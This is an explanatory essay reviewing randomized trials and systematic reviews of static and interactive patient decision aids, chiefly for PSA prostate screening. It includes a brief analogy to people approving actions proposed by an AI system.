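# Interactive and static patient decision aids in randomized trials, and what they suggest for people who approve AI actions

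## What a patient decision aid is and how trials measure it

A patient decision aid is a tool that helps a person choose between medical options when more than one is reasonable. It may be a booklet, a video or a computer program. It sets out the decision, gives the benefits and harms of each option, and helps the patient see which of those matter most to them. Clinicians use it alongside their own advice. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* (2024), a review from an international network that pools the results of medical trials, covers 209 randomized trials on 71 decisions. In these trials, researchers compared an aid with usual care, which is what patients receive without an aid. Here it meant general information, a guideline summary or nothing at all. In a smaller group of head-to-head trials, researchers compared two aids with each other. These trials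 bear most directly on whether interactive material helps people understand a medical choice better.

### The PSA test as an example

The prostate-specific antigen (PSA) test is a blood test that can point to prostate cancer before a man has symptoms. Screening also finds some cancers that grow so slowly they would never have troubled him, which doctors call overdiagnosis. Treating these cancers can cause urinary, sexual or bowel problems without any benefit.

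The best-known figures on prostate cancer screening come from a European trial that began in 1993. *Web-Based Versus Usual Care and Other Formats of Decision Aids* (Baptista, Teles Sampaio and colleagues, 2018) reports that after 13 years, one man avoided death from prostate cancer for every 781 invited to screening, and doctors detected 27 extra cancers. By 23 years, the balance had improved to one death prevented per 456 men invited and per 12 men diagnosed, according to *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* (Roobol, de Vos and colleagues, 2025). The absolute benefit is still small. NEJM Clinician reports that 1.4% of men in the screening group died of prostate cancer, compared with 1.6% of the others. False alarms are far more common than prevented deaths. Tampere University's *Study confirms sustained reduction in prostate cancer mortality with PSA screening* (2025) reports that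 16% of participants had a raised PSA level in the initial tests, and biopsies confirmed cancer in only 24% of those men. About one in eight participants therefore had a raised level but no confirmed cancer.

These numbers alone can't determine what a man of sixty should do. If he dreads cancer most, a chance of one in several hundred may be worth a lot of trouble. If he cares more about avoiding incontinence or impotence, he may decline screening without having misread the evidence. People who know the results well disagree. Anssi Auvinen, one of the trial's principal investigators, told Tampere University that screening can substantially reduce deaths from prostate cancer. *The PSA Screening Test and Humility*, published in Sensible Medicine, cites the same 23-year results in support of its writer's reluctance to have the test. Researchers call such a decision preference-sensitive because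 it has more than one medically reasonable option, so the best choice depends on what the patient values.

### Medium and interactivity

Stacey and Volk (2021), in *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration*, say that a patient decision aid must at least describe the health problem, make the decision explicit, provide information on options, benefits and harms, and help patients clarify which of these matter most. A leaflet that only urges men to get tested does not meet this definition. Probabilities, stories from other patients and step-by-step guidance are optional.

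Decision aids differ greatly in form and size. Elwyn, O'Connor and colleagues (2009) rated the quality of thirty aids in *Assessing the Quality of Decision Support Technologies*. These included a seven-page text on steroid injections for tennis elbow, a 51-minute video on coronary artery disease, and Prosdex, a website on PSA screening with 84 pages and 12 video clips.

A static patient decision aid has the same content in the same order for every user. A pamphlet is static, and so is a video, even if the viewer can pause it. An interactive aid is a computer aid whose content or order changes with what the user does, asks or enters. A PDF on a website is therefore static, even though the patient needs a computer to read it.

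Hoffman, Volk and colleagues (2013), in *Delivering patient decision aids on the Internet*, sort online aids into three groups. Some are merely available on the Internet, such as a paper brochure later posted for download. Others are adapted for the Internet, as when developers turn a paper worksheet into an online questionnaire. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a good trial result for the original does not show that the adapted version works. Only the third group, which they call Internet-based, was designed for the web from the start. These aids may tailor information to the user or let family members join the discussion. In October 2012 a Canadian inventory held 270 aids, 198 of them online in some form. Most of those were brochures, worksheets or videos for use offline, and only a few were built for interactive use.

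We may learn little about interaction from comparing web-based aids with paper ones. Baptista and colleagues, for instance, counted an aid as web-based if users reached it over a network connection, and left out CD-ROMs. Their definition includes websites of fixed text but excludes branching programs on disc.

Some interactive aids offer content control, which lets users choose the order, detail or type of information. Others use tailoring, in which the program selects or adjusts information to fit the user. Many include a values clarification exercise, a task such as rating or trading off outcomes that is meant to show users what matters to them. Patients can also do such an exercise on paper, so including one does not by itself make an aid interactive.

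### What researchers measure

Researchers judge a decision aid by what patients know, how they feel about the decision, and whether the choice fits their values. *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids* (Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues, 2013) explains why they don't judge it by whether its users end up healthier. Preference-sensitive decisions have no option that is best for everyone, because patients differ in what they would give up for a longer life. Health outcomes also depend on luck. A patient who chooses surgery for good reasons may suffer a rare complication, but this does not make the choice a bad one.

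The **knowledge score** is the share of factual questions about the options that a patient answers correctly, usually on a scale of 0 to 100. It is the most direct sign that the patient understood the information. However, trials don't use a common test. Sepucha and colleagues found 59 knowledge measures in 86 trials, and researchers had written 36 of them specifically for the trial at hand. Ten points on one test may not equal ten points on another, and questions drawn from an aid's own text may favour patients who have just read it.

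**Accurate risk perception** means that the patient gives a probability within the range the evidence supports. For example, a man might be asked how many of 1,000 men invited to PSA screening avoid death from prostate cancer over two decades. "About two" is close to the European result, but a man who answers "fifty" is badly wrong, though he may do well on true-or-false questions about the prostate. Researchers usually report the share of people who answer correctly. In *The effect of a decision aid intervention on decision making*, a study of an aid on heart disease, that share rose by 33 percentage points after participants viewed the aid.

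**Decisional conflict** is a person's own report of feeling uncertain, uninformed, unclear about values or unsupported. Trials usually measure it with the Decisional Conflict Scale, which 47 of the 86 trials used. *User Manual* (O'Connor, 1993) sets out the standard version. The patient reads 16 statements, such as "I know the benefits of each option" and "I feel sure about what to choose", and rates each from 0 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree). The score is the average rating multiplied by 25, so it runs from 0 (no conflict) to 100 (extreme conflict). Suppose a man considering the PSA test answers as follows.

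| Part of the scale | Statements | His ratings | Sum | Average × 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 1–3 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 16.7 |
| Values clarity | 4–6 | 2, 2, 3 | 7 | 58.3 |
| Support | 7–9 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 16.7 |
| Uncertainty | 10–12 | 2, 3, 3 | 8 | 66.7 |
| Effective decision | 13–16 | 1, 2, 2, 2 | 7 | 43.8 |
| Whole scale | 1–16 | | 26 | 40.6 |

His ratings add up to 26, which divided by 16 and multiplied by 25 gives a score of 40.6. O'Connor associates scores below 25 with people who go ahead with a decision, and scores above 37.5 with people who delay or feel unsure about carrying it out, so this man will probably put it off. He thinks he has enough information but does not know what he wants. Moving one answer by one step changes the score by about 1.6 points, so a five-point difference between two groups in a trial amounts to about three one-step changes per person.

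The decisional conflict scale measures what O'Connor calls "personal perceptions". A man who wrongly believes that the PSA test saves one life in ten can strongly agree that he knows its benefits, and he will get 0, the best possible score, on that statement. O'Connor cites research in which people with more decisional conflict were more likely to fail a knowledge test, but people who feel informed don't always know more. *How does feeling informed relate to being informed?* (2010) surveyed 2,575 American adults who had made one of nine common medical decisions in the previous two years. Just over a third felt extremely well informed. Overall, how informed people felt was unrelated to their knowledge scores. For cancer screening, the people who felt best informed tended to know less, though that result fell just short of statistical significance. For every type of decision, people who trusted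 their doctor more felt better informed. Some participants may have known more when they made the choice than when they were interviewed, which weakens the finding somewhat. Even so, a fall in decisional conflict is poor evidence of understanding unless knowledge scores also rise.

Another problem is that most studies did not report at what point in the decision people filled in the scale, according to *Decisional Conflict Scale Use over 20 Years*. This matters because people may well feel less conflicted a month after choosing than an hour before.

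Researchers record which option people chose or say they will choose. For PSA screening, this is easy to count but hard to interpret. If fewer men take the test after using an aid, the aid may have corrected an overestimate of the benefit, or it may have frightened them off.

A choice is **values-congruent** if it matches what the informed patient said mattered most. This outcome is the closest to an aid's purpose, but researchers have measured it least well. Only 13 of the 86 trials included it. Six of those used a composite that generally counted a choice as informed if the patient passed a knowledge threshold, felt clear about their values and could state a preference. Sepucha and colleagues point out that an aid could raise this composite just by improving knowledge and lowering decisional conflict, without bringing anyone's choice closer to their goals.

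### How to read the results

The simplest way to report an effect is the mean difference, one group's average minus the other's. In Cochrane's pooled trials, people who used an aid scored 11.9 points higher out of 100 on knowledge than people in usual care. When trials use different tests, reviewers often use the standardized mean difference (SMD), which divides the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If one group averages 70 and the other 65, with a standard deviation of 10, the SMD is 0.5. For yes-or-no outcomes, reviewers use the risk ratio, the proportion in one group divided by the proportion in the other. Cochrane's risk ratio of 1.94 for accurate risk perception means that the proportion of people who understood the risks accurately was nearly twice as high among aid users as among people in usual care.

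A 95% confidence interval shows how precise such an estimate is. If researchers repeated a trial many times, about 95 in 100 of these intervals would contain the true effect. If an interval includes 0 for a difference, or 1 for a ratio, there may be no effect. For example, Cochrane found that regret about the decision was 1.23 points lower with an aid, but the interval ran from 3.05 points lower to 0.59 points higher, which includes 0.

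In an intention-to-treat analysis, researchers keep everyone in the group to which chance assigned them, whether or not they used what they received. This avoids bias from differences between people who use it and people who don't. *Screening history and risk of death from prostate cancer* reports that in the Finnish part of the PSA trial, men who never took up their invitations had 1.7 times the death rate from all causes of men who received no invitation. Skipping a blood test for one cancer is very unlikely to cause such a difference, so these men must have differed from the rest in other ways. Similarly, if half the patients in a trial never open a website, those who do may already be keener readers, and a comparison restricted to them would make the site look more effective than it is.

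### Why interaction might help, and why it might not

Hoffman and colleagues gather theoretical arguments for interactive aids. First, a program can show patients the figures that apply to them, such as those for a 70-year-old with heart trouble. According to the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory of persuasion, people attend to information and work through it more actively when they see it as relevant to themselves. Second, patients can learn actively through quizzes, which can reinforce facts and correct unrealistic hopes, and through rating each risk and benefit, which makes them think about what it would mean for their own lives. These tasks may also build patients' confidence that they can handle the decision. Third, patients can spend longer on a hard point in a program and return to it later, whereas a video runs at one speed for everybody.

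These theories mostly predict engagement, however, which does not guarantee comprehension. Patients have limited attention, and using menus and sliders and entering data leaves them less of it for the risks of a biopsy. Hoffman and colleagues note that the reports of the first trials of online aids did not make clear whether anyone had tested the aids for ease of use beforehand, so a clumsy interface might explain a poor result.

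Patients who choose what to read in a decision aid may also miss information. One menopause aid in the sample that Elwyn and colleagues rated ran to 441 web pages, and probably few women read them all. Hoffman and colleagues accept that letting patients set their own level of detail may conflict with the standards for decision aids, under which everyone receives the same essential information. They cite a 2003 trial of 226 men, in which those who watched a video about PSA screening at the clinic were more likely to see the whole aid than those who used a website at home. The groups differed in both place and medium, so the website's format may not explain the result. When Hoffman and colleagues wrote, only four of the 86 trials in the latest Cochrane review had involved Internet delivery, and theory could not settle whether the benefit of choice was larger than the harm from missed information.

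The same uncertainty arises when an AI system acting for someone stops to ask permission. The person it acts for, the principal, might run a small firm whose AI system proposes to move all its customer records to a new supplier. Like the man considering a PSA test, she must rely on someone else's description of consequences she could not have worked out alone. In her case, the description may come from the system whose proposal she is judging. She could read a fixed summary, or question the system and try different assumptions. Questioning the system might help her understand what she is approving, or it might only make her feel that she understands it.

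## What the systematic reviews find

### Decision aids compared with usual care

People who use a decision aid know more about their options than people who don't. This is the best-supported finding in the field, and its largest source is the Cochrane review published in full as *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), which covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants. The table gives the review's main results. The last column uses GRADE, a scheme reviewers use to rate how much they trust an estimate. "High" means further research is very unlikely to change their confidence in the estimate, and "moderate" means further research may well change the estimate itself.

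| Outcome | Effect of an aid, compared with usual care | 95% confidence interval | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge score (0–100) | 11.90 points higher | 10.60 to 13.19 | 107 | High |
| Accurate risk perception | 1.94 times as many people | 1.61 to 2.34 | 25 | High |
| Feeling uninformed (0–100) | 10.02 points lower | 7.74 to 12.31 | 58 | High |
| Feeling unclear about values (0–100) | 7.86 points lower | 6.02 to 9.69 | 55 | High |
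| Values-congruent choice | 1.75 times as many people | 1.44 to 2.13 | 21 | Moderate |

The previous edition of the review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Légaré and colleagues, 2017), provides a baseline that makes a ratio such as 1.94 easier to picture. It estimated that 27 in 100 people perceived the risks accurately under usual care and 57 in 100 did so with an aid. That is a big improvement, but more than four in ten people still had a wrong idea of the risks after using an aid. The average knowledge score was 57 out of 100 under usual care, and an aid raised it to about 70.

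The results for how patients feel are less trustworthy than the results for knowledge, even though both have the same rating. Patients usually know whether they have received a special booklet or program, and those who have may report feeling better informed for that reason alone. Enthusiasm about receiving one is less likely to raise their scores on a factual test. In 161 of the 209 trials, the reports were too vague for the reviewers to judge whether participants and staff knew who was in which group.

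Cochrane rates the evidence on whether patients' choices matched their values as only moderate because few of the trials measured this. Stacey and colleagues had rated it low in 2017, partly because researchers measured the match in different ways and had no accepted standard.

Evidence for decision aids can be rated high overall but low for a particular medical decision. *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice*, which pooled 19 trials, rated the evidence that aids improve men's knowledge of prostate screening as low quality. It also found that most of these aids explained the benefits and harms of screening but not how accurate the tests are.

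### Why these results can't rank formats

Cochrane's averages combine pamphlets, videos and websites, and every comparison is with usual care. Comparing the gains in website trials with those in pamphlet trials would not reliably rank the formats, because usual care differs so much from trial to trial. In the trials that Stacey and colleagues pooled, the average knowledge score in the usual-care group ranged from 27 to 85 out of 100.

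Suppose one trial tests a website on patients who would score 30 out of 100 under usual care, and the website raises their score to 55. Another trial tests a pamphlet on patients who would score 80, and the pamphlet raises their score to 90. The website added 25 points and the pamphlet added 10, but the pamphlet could not have added more than 20, and nobody knows how many the website would have added in the second trial. The difference may come entirely from the patients, the test or the quality of usual care rather than the format.

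A review of aids for women with health problems that affect pregnancy found a similar result. *The effectiveness of decision aids for pregnancy related decision-making* (Whybrow, Webster and colleagues, 2022) pooled five trials of paper aids and five of computer aids, with 4,028 women in total. Overall, the aids lowered decisional conflict by 3.7 points more than the control did, with minimal variation between paper and computer aids.

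The decision the women faced made more difference than the aid's format. Women with a medical condition such as epilepsy or depression gained 6.6 points from an aid, while women choosing how to give birth after a caesarean section gained 2.4. The women with medical conditions also started out more conflicted. Three of the five paper aids were for them, compared with two of the five computer aids, which gave paper a slight advantage in the comparison.

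The care that the control group received also mattered. One paper aid and one computer aid barely lowered conflict (by 0.0 and 0.3 points). In both trials, the women in the control group attended a specialist clinic for birth after a caesarean. Patients who already have a good adviser probably gain less from any aid.

The history of the Cochrane review also gives weak evidence that computer aids don't teach patients much more than paper ones. *Decision aids for patients facing health treatment or screening decisions* (1999), an early review of 17 trials, reported a 19-point gain in knowledge. The gain was about 13 points in the Cochrane editions of 2014 and 2017, and 12 in 2024. Computer aids went from rare to common over those years, so if they taught much more than paper, we might expect the average gain to have grown. But usual care may also have improved as more patients could look things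 up for themselves, which would shrink the gain from any aid.

### Detailed aids compared with simple ones

Reviewers used to pool trials that compared detailed aids with simple ones. In the 1999 review, the detailed aids reduced decisional conflict more than the simple ones, but they were only marginally better at improving knowledge, and patients were no more satisfied. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2014) pooled 19 such trials that measured knowledge and found that scores were 5.52 points higher with detailed aids than with simple ones (3.90 to 7.15). It also found that scores were 13.34 points higher with aids than with usual care. The two figures come from different trials, so we can't add them, but they suggest that most of the benefit comes from having any decent aid and that detail adds a smaller amount.

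Detail may also change what people choose. In three trials on hormone therapy for the menopause, women who received the detailed aid were 27% less likely to choose the treatment (risk ratio 0.73, 0.55 to 0.98).

These trials bear on interactive aids only indirectly, because the amount of detail in an aid is separate from whether it is interactive. A long booklet is detailed but static, and an interactive program can be short and tell the patient very little. But computer aids often contain far more material than leaflets. If patients learn more from a computer aid, the extra material may be the cause, and a longer leaflet might have worked just as well. To isolate the effect of interaction, researchers would have to give both groups the same facts.

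In 2017, Stacey and colleagues removed 28 trials that compared detailed with simple aids from their review, "to provide a more focused review". The 2024 edition also includes only trials that compared an aid with usual care. This suits a clinic deciding whether to offer an aid, but the largest review in the field no longer covers the trials that would help someone choose between two aids. That question was still open when the trials were removed, as the 2014 edition had concluded that little was known about how much detail an aid needs.

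### Computer aids compared with print and video

*Computerised decision aids* (Sheehan and Sherman, 2012) reviewed 28 trials of 26 computer aids. The computer aids improved knowledge and lowered decisional conflict compared with standard consultations or education, and their effects were similar to those of other aids. The larger effects on knowledge and risk perception came from trials that used the computer's interactive features.

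These two findings can both be true. Suppose 20 of 28 computer aids are booklets on a screen, which teach patients as much as paper would, and the other eight are interactive and add seven points each. The average advantage of computer aids is then two points. A review of modest-sized trials could easily miss this difference and describe the formats as similar, even though the interactive aids were clearly better.

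However, we might see the same pattern even if interaction did nothing. The trials with interactive features may have had weaker control groups or easier tests, or the teams that could afford to build such features may also have written clearer text. Sheehan and Sherman observed which trials reported large effects, but we would need a head-to-head trial to learn why. They left open whether tailored information and values clarification help.

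Baptista and colleagues asked a narrower question, pooling seven trials with 4,714 men who were deciding about PSA screening. They compared web-based aids separately with usual care, printed aids and videos. In the table, positive numbers for knowledge and negative numbers for decisional conflict favour the web-based aid.

| Web-based aid compared with | Knowledge, SMD | Knowledge, points out of 100 | Decisional conflict, points out of 100 |
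|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 0.46 (0.18 to 0.75) | 10.66 (6.78 to 14.53) | −7.07 (−9.44 to −4.71) |
| Printed aid | 0.00 (−0.11 to 0.11) | −0.01 (−2.23 to 2.22) | 0.68 (−1.46 to 2.83) |
| Video aid | −0.50 (−0.88 to −0.12) | −11.9 (−19.19 to −4.61) | No significant difference (one trial) |

The comparison with print is unusually precise, with an interval that excludes even a three-point advantage in men's knowledge from web-based aids. Baptista and colleagues rate this evidence as high quality, though it rests on fewer trials than that rating might suggest. Four trials compared web with print, but only two reported enough data to pool, and one of those supplied 1,261 of the 1,367 men. The pooled figure is therefore close to the result of a single large trial. The two trials that were not pooled also found no difference in knowledge.

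A more serious limit is that these trials mostly compared paper with screens. The printed aids largely repeated the websites' text, and Baptista and colleagues say that similar results may not be surprising when the content is the same. The trials are good evidence that men learn about as much from paper as from a screen when both carry the same information, but weaker evidence about what happens when a program responds to the user. Print also had an advantage because men with a paper aid could keep it beside them while they answered the knowledge questions.

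The gap between web and video is large but uncertain, because it comes from two small trials. In the larger one, the 2003 trial, men used a website at home or watched a video at the clinic, and nearly 40% of those assigned to the website looked at none of it. The difference was no longer statistically significant when Baptista and colleagues removed trials at high risk of bias. But that left a single trial with 111 men in the two groups, which could detect only a large difference, so the result doesn't show that the formats are equal.

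Video may also be a good way to explain things. *The effectiveness of visual-based interventions on health literacy in health care*, a review of health information in general, pooled five studies and found that people understood videos better than written material, by 0.65 standard deviations (0.48 to 0.82). If a static video beats a website, narration and pictures may matter more to comprehension than interactivity.

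Baptista and colleagues also report a "slight decrease" in PSA testing with web-based aids compared with video, but they give a risk ratio of 1.12 (1.01 to 1.25). By the usual convention, a ratio above 1 means more men in the web group had the test, not fewer. The figure comes from one trial, so it would be unwise to draw conclusions from it.

### Which features go with better results

Syrowatka, Krömker and colleagues (2016), in *Features of Computer-Based Decision Aids*, tried to find out which parts of a computer aid help. They first sorted the aids in 58 studies by six features: content control, tailoring, patient narratives (stories or videos of other patients), values clarification, feedback (such as quiz results or a summary of the patient's preferences) and social support (such as questions to take to the doctor).

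They then calculated a standardized mean difference for each of the 26 randomized trials that reported knowledge or decisional conflict. On average, computer aids beat their controls by 0.54 on knowledge and 0.35 on decisional conflict, where a positive number means less conflict. The results varied widely between trials. I², the share of that variation that chance doesn't explain, was 84% for knowledge and 75% for conflict.

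To see whether the features explained this disagreement, Syrowatka and colleagues compared the average result of trials whose aid had a given feature with the average of those whose aid lacked it. The P value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the feature had no effect. The number of trials is in brackets.

| Feature | Knowledge: with / without | P | Decisional conflict: with / without | P |
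|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content control | 0.59 (15) / 0.23 (3) | .008 | 0.39 (14) / 0.29 (7) | .42 |
| Tailoring | 0.40 (10) / 0.71 (8) | .08 | 0.25 (12) / 0.52 (9) | .07 |
| Patient narratives | 0.43 (8) / 0.65 (10) | .26 | 0.17 (8) / 0.46 (13) | .005 |
| Values clarification | 0.48 (11) / 0.67 (7) | .42 | 0.36 (13) / 0.36 (8) | .97 |
| Feedback | 0.46 (8) / 0.60 (10) | .40 | 0.32 (11) / 0.39 (10) | .63 |
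| Social support | 0.58 (10) / 0.50 (8) | .67 | 0.38 (11) / 0.34 (10) | .75 |

Patients gained more knowledge from aids with content control than from aids without it, and less from tailored aids than from untailored ones. Syrowatka and colleagues write that tailoring "reduced" the quality of decisions, but patients with tailored aids still knew more than the control groups, by 0.40 standard deviations.

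Syrowatka and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that patients may distrust a personal risk estimate if it leaves out something they think important, or if they can't see how the program calculated it. A program that selects information for the patient may also leave out something the patient needs. With content control, patients select the information themselves. Syrowatka and colleagues still recommend safeguards so that everyone sees the essential evidence before deciding.

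This explanation may be right, but the analysis gives it little support. Each trial randomized patients to an aid or a control, and none randomized them to aids with or without a particular feature. The trials being compared therefore also differ in their patients, decisions, tests and controls.

Syrowatka and colleagues averaged trials that compared an aid with usual care together with trials that compared it with a plainer aid, and this alone could produce their result for tailoring. Suppose a plain computer aid improves knowledge by 0.6 standard deviations over usual care, and tailoring adds another 0.1. Researchers testing tailoring will naturally compare a tailored aid with a plain one and report a gain of 0.1, while researchers testing a plain aid against usual care will report 0.6. If a reviewer compares the two sets of trials, tailoring will look harmful even though it helps.

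The result for content control has a different weakness, since only three of the 18 knowledge trials lacked the feature. The category also includes glossaries, summaries and narration, which make a text clearer without giving the reader any choice. Optional "learn more" sections come closer to real choice, and aids that had them did better on knowledge (0.76 against 0.38, P = .05). But menus and search functions also offer choice, and aids that had them did slightly worse (0.47 against 0.59, P = .56). Syrowatka and colleagues suspect that many papers didn't mention their aids' menus, which would mean some aids are in the wrong group.

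Most aids also combined several features. Of the 58 studies, 23 tested an aid with at least five of the six features. If tailored aids often also included patient stories, a comparison of tailored and untailored aids can't show which feature made the difference. A statistical model that includes all the features together might help separate their effects, but Syrowatka and colleagues judged that they had too few trials for one.

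Finally, besides the six main features, they tested narrower types, such as tailoring by age or by illness. Their two results tables contain 55 tests, six of which have a P value below .05. About three would fall below .05 by chance even if no feature had any effect. A common correction is to divide .05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about .0009. The P value for content control, .008, is well above this threshold. The only result that seems to fall below it is for programs that tell patients whether their initial choice fits their stated values. These programs were associated with smaller gains in knowledge (0.17 against 0.60), but only two trials tested them.

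Syrowatka and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and call their results "hypothesis-generating", which seems right. The results are a reason for researchers to test content control directly and for designers not to assume that tailoring helps.

### Reviews since 2024

Newer reviews include more trials but do little to separate the effect of interaction from other factors. *Effectiveness of computerised decision aids for patients with chronic diseases* (Wu, Yeh and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 22 randomized trials. Computer aids improved knowledge and reduced decisional conflict, but had no significant effect on regret, satisfaction, anxiety or quality of life. The certainty of the evidence was low overall. Because the review averages results across computer aids, it doesn't show whether static aids would have helped these patients as much.

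The most striking result in favour of web-based aids comes from *Effects of Decision Aids on Decision Knowledge, Conflict, and Satisfaction*, a 2026 review of aids for cancer patients. Across 15 studies with 2,121 participants, aids improved knowledge by 0.91 standard deviations over usual care. The improvement was 2.43 for web-based aids (1.22 to 3.64) and 0.47 for brochures (0.07 to 0.87). These two intervals don't overlap, but the review describes the intervals as overlapping substantially and concludes that there is no clear evidence of a difference between delivery methods.

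The cautious conclusion is still correct, for other reasons. The comparison is again between different trials, and their results were very inconsistent (I² was 95%). The 2.43 is also hard to believe. If scores follow a bell curve, it means the average patient with a web-based aid knew more than 99% of patients in usual care. Baptista and colleagues found 0.46 for web-based aids against usual care, about a fifth as much. A few unusual trials, or tests on which nearly everyone in a group scored the same, are a more likely explanation than a sudden, large improvement in the quality of websites.

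The labels that reviews use can also hide whether an aid is static or interactive. *Digital Decision Aids to Support Decision-Making in Palliative and End-of-Life Dementia Care*, from 2025, pooled four randomized trials, two for each of two outcomes, and the "digital" aids in all four were videos. With a video, the odds that participants preferred comfort care were 3.81 times as high as in the control group (1.92 to 7.56), but there was no clear effect on recorded orders not to send the patient to hospital. By contrast, *Measuring decision aid effectiveness for end-of-life care* counts static and interactive online aids separately. Of its 43 studies, ten used static online aids and seven used interactive ones.

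A network meta-analysis could in principle make better use of the existing trials. *Introduction to network meta-analysis* (Brignardello-Petersen and Guyatt, 2024) explains that this method compares several treatments at once and uses indirect evidence from trials that share a comparator. For example, if interactive aids beat usual care by 12 points and static aids beat it by 9, the indirect estimate puts interactive aids 3 points ahead. This estimate is sound only if the two sets of trials are alike in everything else that affects the result, including what "usual care" meant.

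No one appears to have published a network meta-analysis that separates static from interactive decision aids. Researchers would have to work out from each report what the program did, and account for usual-care groups whose scores range from 27 to 85. Trials that randomize patients directly between two aids avoid the problem of varying usual-care scores. They also avoid much of the uncertainty about what each program did if the researchers describe both aids well.

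## Trials that set a computer aid against a pamphlet or a video

Baptista and colleagues found five trials in which researchers gave men considering the PSA test either a website or another kind of decision aid. The trials differed in how much the researchers kept the same for both groups, which is important but doesn't show in the pooled results. The table shows what each group received, with the number of men in brackets.

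| Trial | Groups | Kept the same | Knowledge | Decisional conflict | PSA testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US clinic, 2003 | Website at home or video at the clinic (226 in all) | Content | Higher with video | Not measured | More tests with the website |
| US primary care, 2007 | Website (226), brochure (196), neither (75) | Text | Same for both aids | Similar for both aids | Fewer tests with either aid than with neither |
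| Australia, 2008 | Website (56), pamphlet (50), video (55) | Content | Same for all | Same for all | Only interest in testing measured |
| Wales, 2010 | Website (129), its text on paper (126), questionnaire only (127), nothing (132) | Text, but not video clips or an interactive tool | Same for both aids | Same for both aids | Fewer tests with the website than on paper |
| US primary care, 2013 | Website (631), booklet (630), usual care (632) | Text, but the website had extra features | Same for both aids | Same for both aids | Same for all |

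"Same" here means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference. In the smaller trials, a modest difference could easily have escaped them.

### The same text on a screen and on paper

In the simplest trial, from 2007, Alex Krist's team gave men aged 50 to 70 a website, a brochure or nothing before a routine check-up. The website and brochure had the same content, which explained prostate cancer, the known benefits and risks of screening, and what doctors are still unsure about.

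Hoffman and colleagues report that men given either aid knew more than men given neither, and that fewer of them had the test. But men given the website reported no less decisional conflict than men given nothing. The control group had only 75 men, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect. Krist told VCU News (2007) that informed patients are less likely to choose screening. It is unclear from the trial, however, whether the aids led doctors and patients to share the decision.

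Evans, Joseph-Williams and colleagues (2010), in *Supporting Informed Decision Making for Prostate Specific Antigen (PSA) Testing*, tested a version of Prosdex, the British website with video clips. The men were aged 50 to 75, lived in South Wales and had never had a PSA test. One group used the website and another received its text on paper. The paper version lacked the clips, which acted out patients' experiences of the test and of treatment, and the "decision stacker", a tool that showed a man his own attitudes for and against testing.

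The knowledge test had 12 true-or-false statements. A man gained a point for each right answer and lost one for each wrong one. The website group averaged 4.90, the paper group 5.40 and the group that only filled in the questionnaire 2.17. For a man who answered all 12, a score of 4.90 corresponds to eight or nine right answers and 2.17 to about seven.

Evans and colleagues also calculated a statistic that we can read as the chance that a random man from one group scores higher than a random man from another, with ties counting as half. A man in the website group had a 70% chance of outscoring a man in the questionnaire group and a 47% chance (39% to 55%) of outscoring a man in the paper group. The second figure is close to 50%, so the website's extra features had no noticeable effect on knowledge, and the slight difference favoured paper.

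These figures cover only the men who completed the questionnaire. About 31% of each aid group did not complete it, compared with 19% of the control group, who had nothing to read first. If the least interested men dropped out of the aid groups, dropout explains part of the gap between those groups and the control group. The comparison between website and paper is more reliable, because both groups lost about the same share of men.

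After six months, doctors' records showed fewer PSA tests in the website group than in either the paper group or the questionnaire group (P = .014). Evans and colleagues think knowledge explains this, because men in the website group who knew more had a less favourable view of the test and less intention of having it. But the men in the paper group knew just as much and more of them had the test, so knowledge alone doesn't seem to explain the difference.

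The acted stories may have discouraged men without teaching them anything that the knowledge test could detect. The decision stacker may have helped men act on opinions they already held, which is what a decision aid is for. The trial can't separate the effects of the stories and the stacker because the website group received both. The difference may also be due to chance, since Evans and colleagues compared the groups on several outcomes and only this one differed.

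In the same trial, men who filled in the questionnaire without seeing any aid were more likely to have a PSA test than men who received nothing. Evans and colleagues had expected this, because questions about prostate cancer draw attention to it. Both aid groups answered the same questions, so the questionnaire doesn't bias the comparison between them, but it could hide part of an aid's effect when the control group doesn't receive it.

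The 2013 trial led by Kathryn Taylor is the largest of the five and comes closest to isolating the effect of interactivity. The ASCO Post reports that the website and the booklet had identical content at an eighth-grade reading level. According to Baptista and colleagues, the website also had testimonials and an interactive version of the values clarification exercise.

*The development of a web- and a print-based decision aid* describes what appears to be the same exercise. The exercise lists five reasons for screening, such as peace of mind, and five against, such as not wanting to find a cancer that might never cause trouble. The man marks the statements that sound like him, and the pattern suggests which way he leans. This works almost as well on paper as on a computer, which may be why the interactive version made so little difference.

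The website and the booklet both improved knowledge and reduced decisional conflict compared with usual care. Conflict was still lower a year later. According to MDedge, no earlier study of a decision aid had found this. Men given the website still knew more than men in usual care after 13 months. But the website did no better than the booklet on either outcome, and the trial was large enough to detect even a small advantage.

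All three groups had similar screening rates after 13 months. More than 86% of the men had been screened before, almost 60% or more of them within the past year, so many were deciding whether to continue a habit. The similar rates therefore don't show that the men ignored what they had read. The Welsh men, by contrast, had never had the test. An aid may change more decisions when people are making the choice for the first time.

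### A website and a video

In the 2003 trial, led by Dominick Frosch, the video and the website had the same content. The men in the video group had time set aside to watch it, while those in the website group could look at the site whenever they liked. Hoffman and colleagues report that the two groups found their aids equally convenient and were equally satisfied.

The video group scored higher on knowledge, and fewer of its members asked for a PSA test. This result resolves the contradiction in Baptista and colleagues' review by showing that the ratio of 1.12 is right and the word "decrease" is wrong.

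The Australian trial is a useful contrast because nearly everyone used what they received. The researchers used newspapers and radio to recruit men over 45 who had never been tested for prostate cancer. They sent each man a 20-minute video, a 28-page pamphlet or a letter with the address of a website. The pamphlet matched the website in content and design. A week later, an interviewer who didn't know which aid a man had received questioned him by telephone.

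In that interview, 96% of the website group, 92% of the video group and 88% of the pamphlet group said they had gone through all the material. Knowledge rose equally in all three groups. Average decisional conflict was 0.10 points higher in the website group than in the pamphlet group on a scale from 0 to 5 (interval from 0.09 lower to 0.28 higher), which is equivalent to 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100 (interval from about 2 lower to 6 higher).

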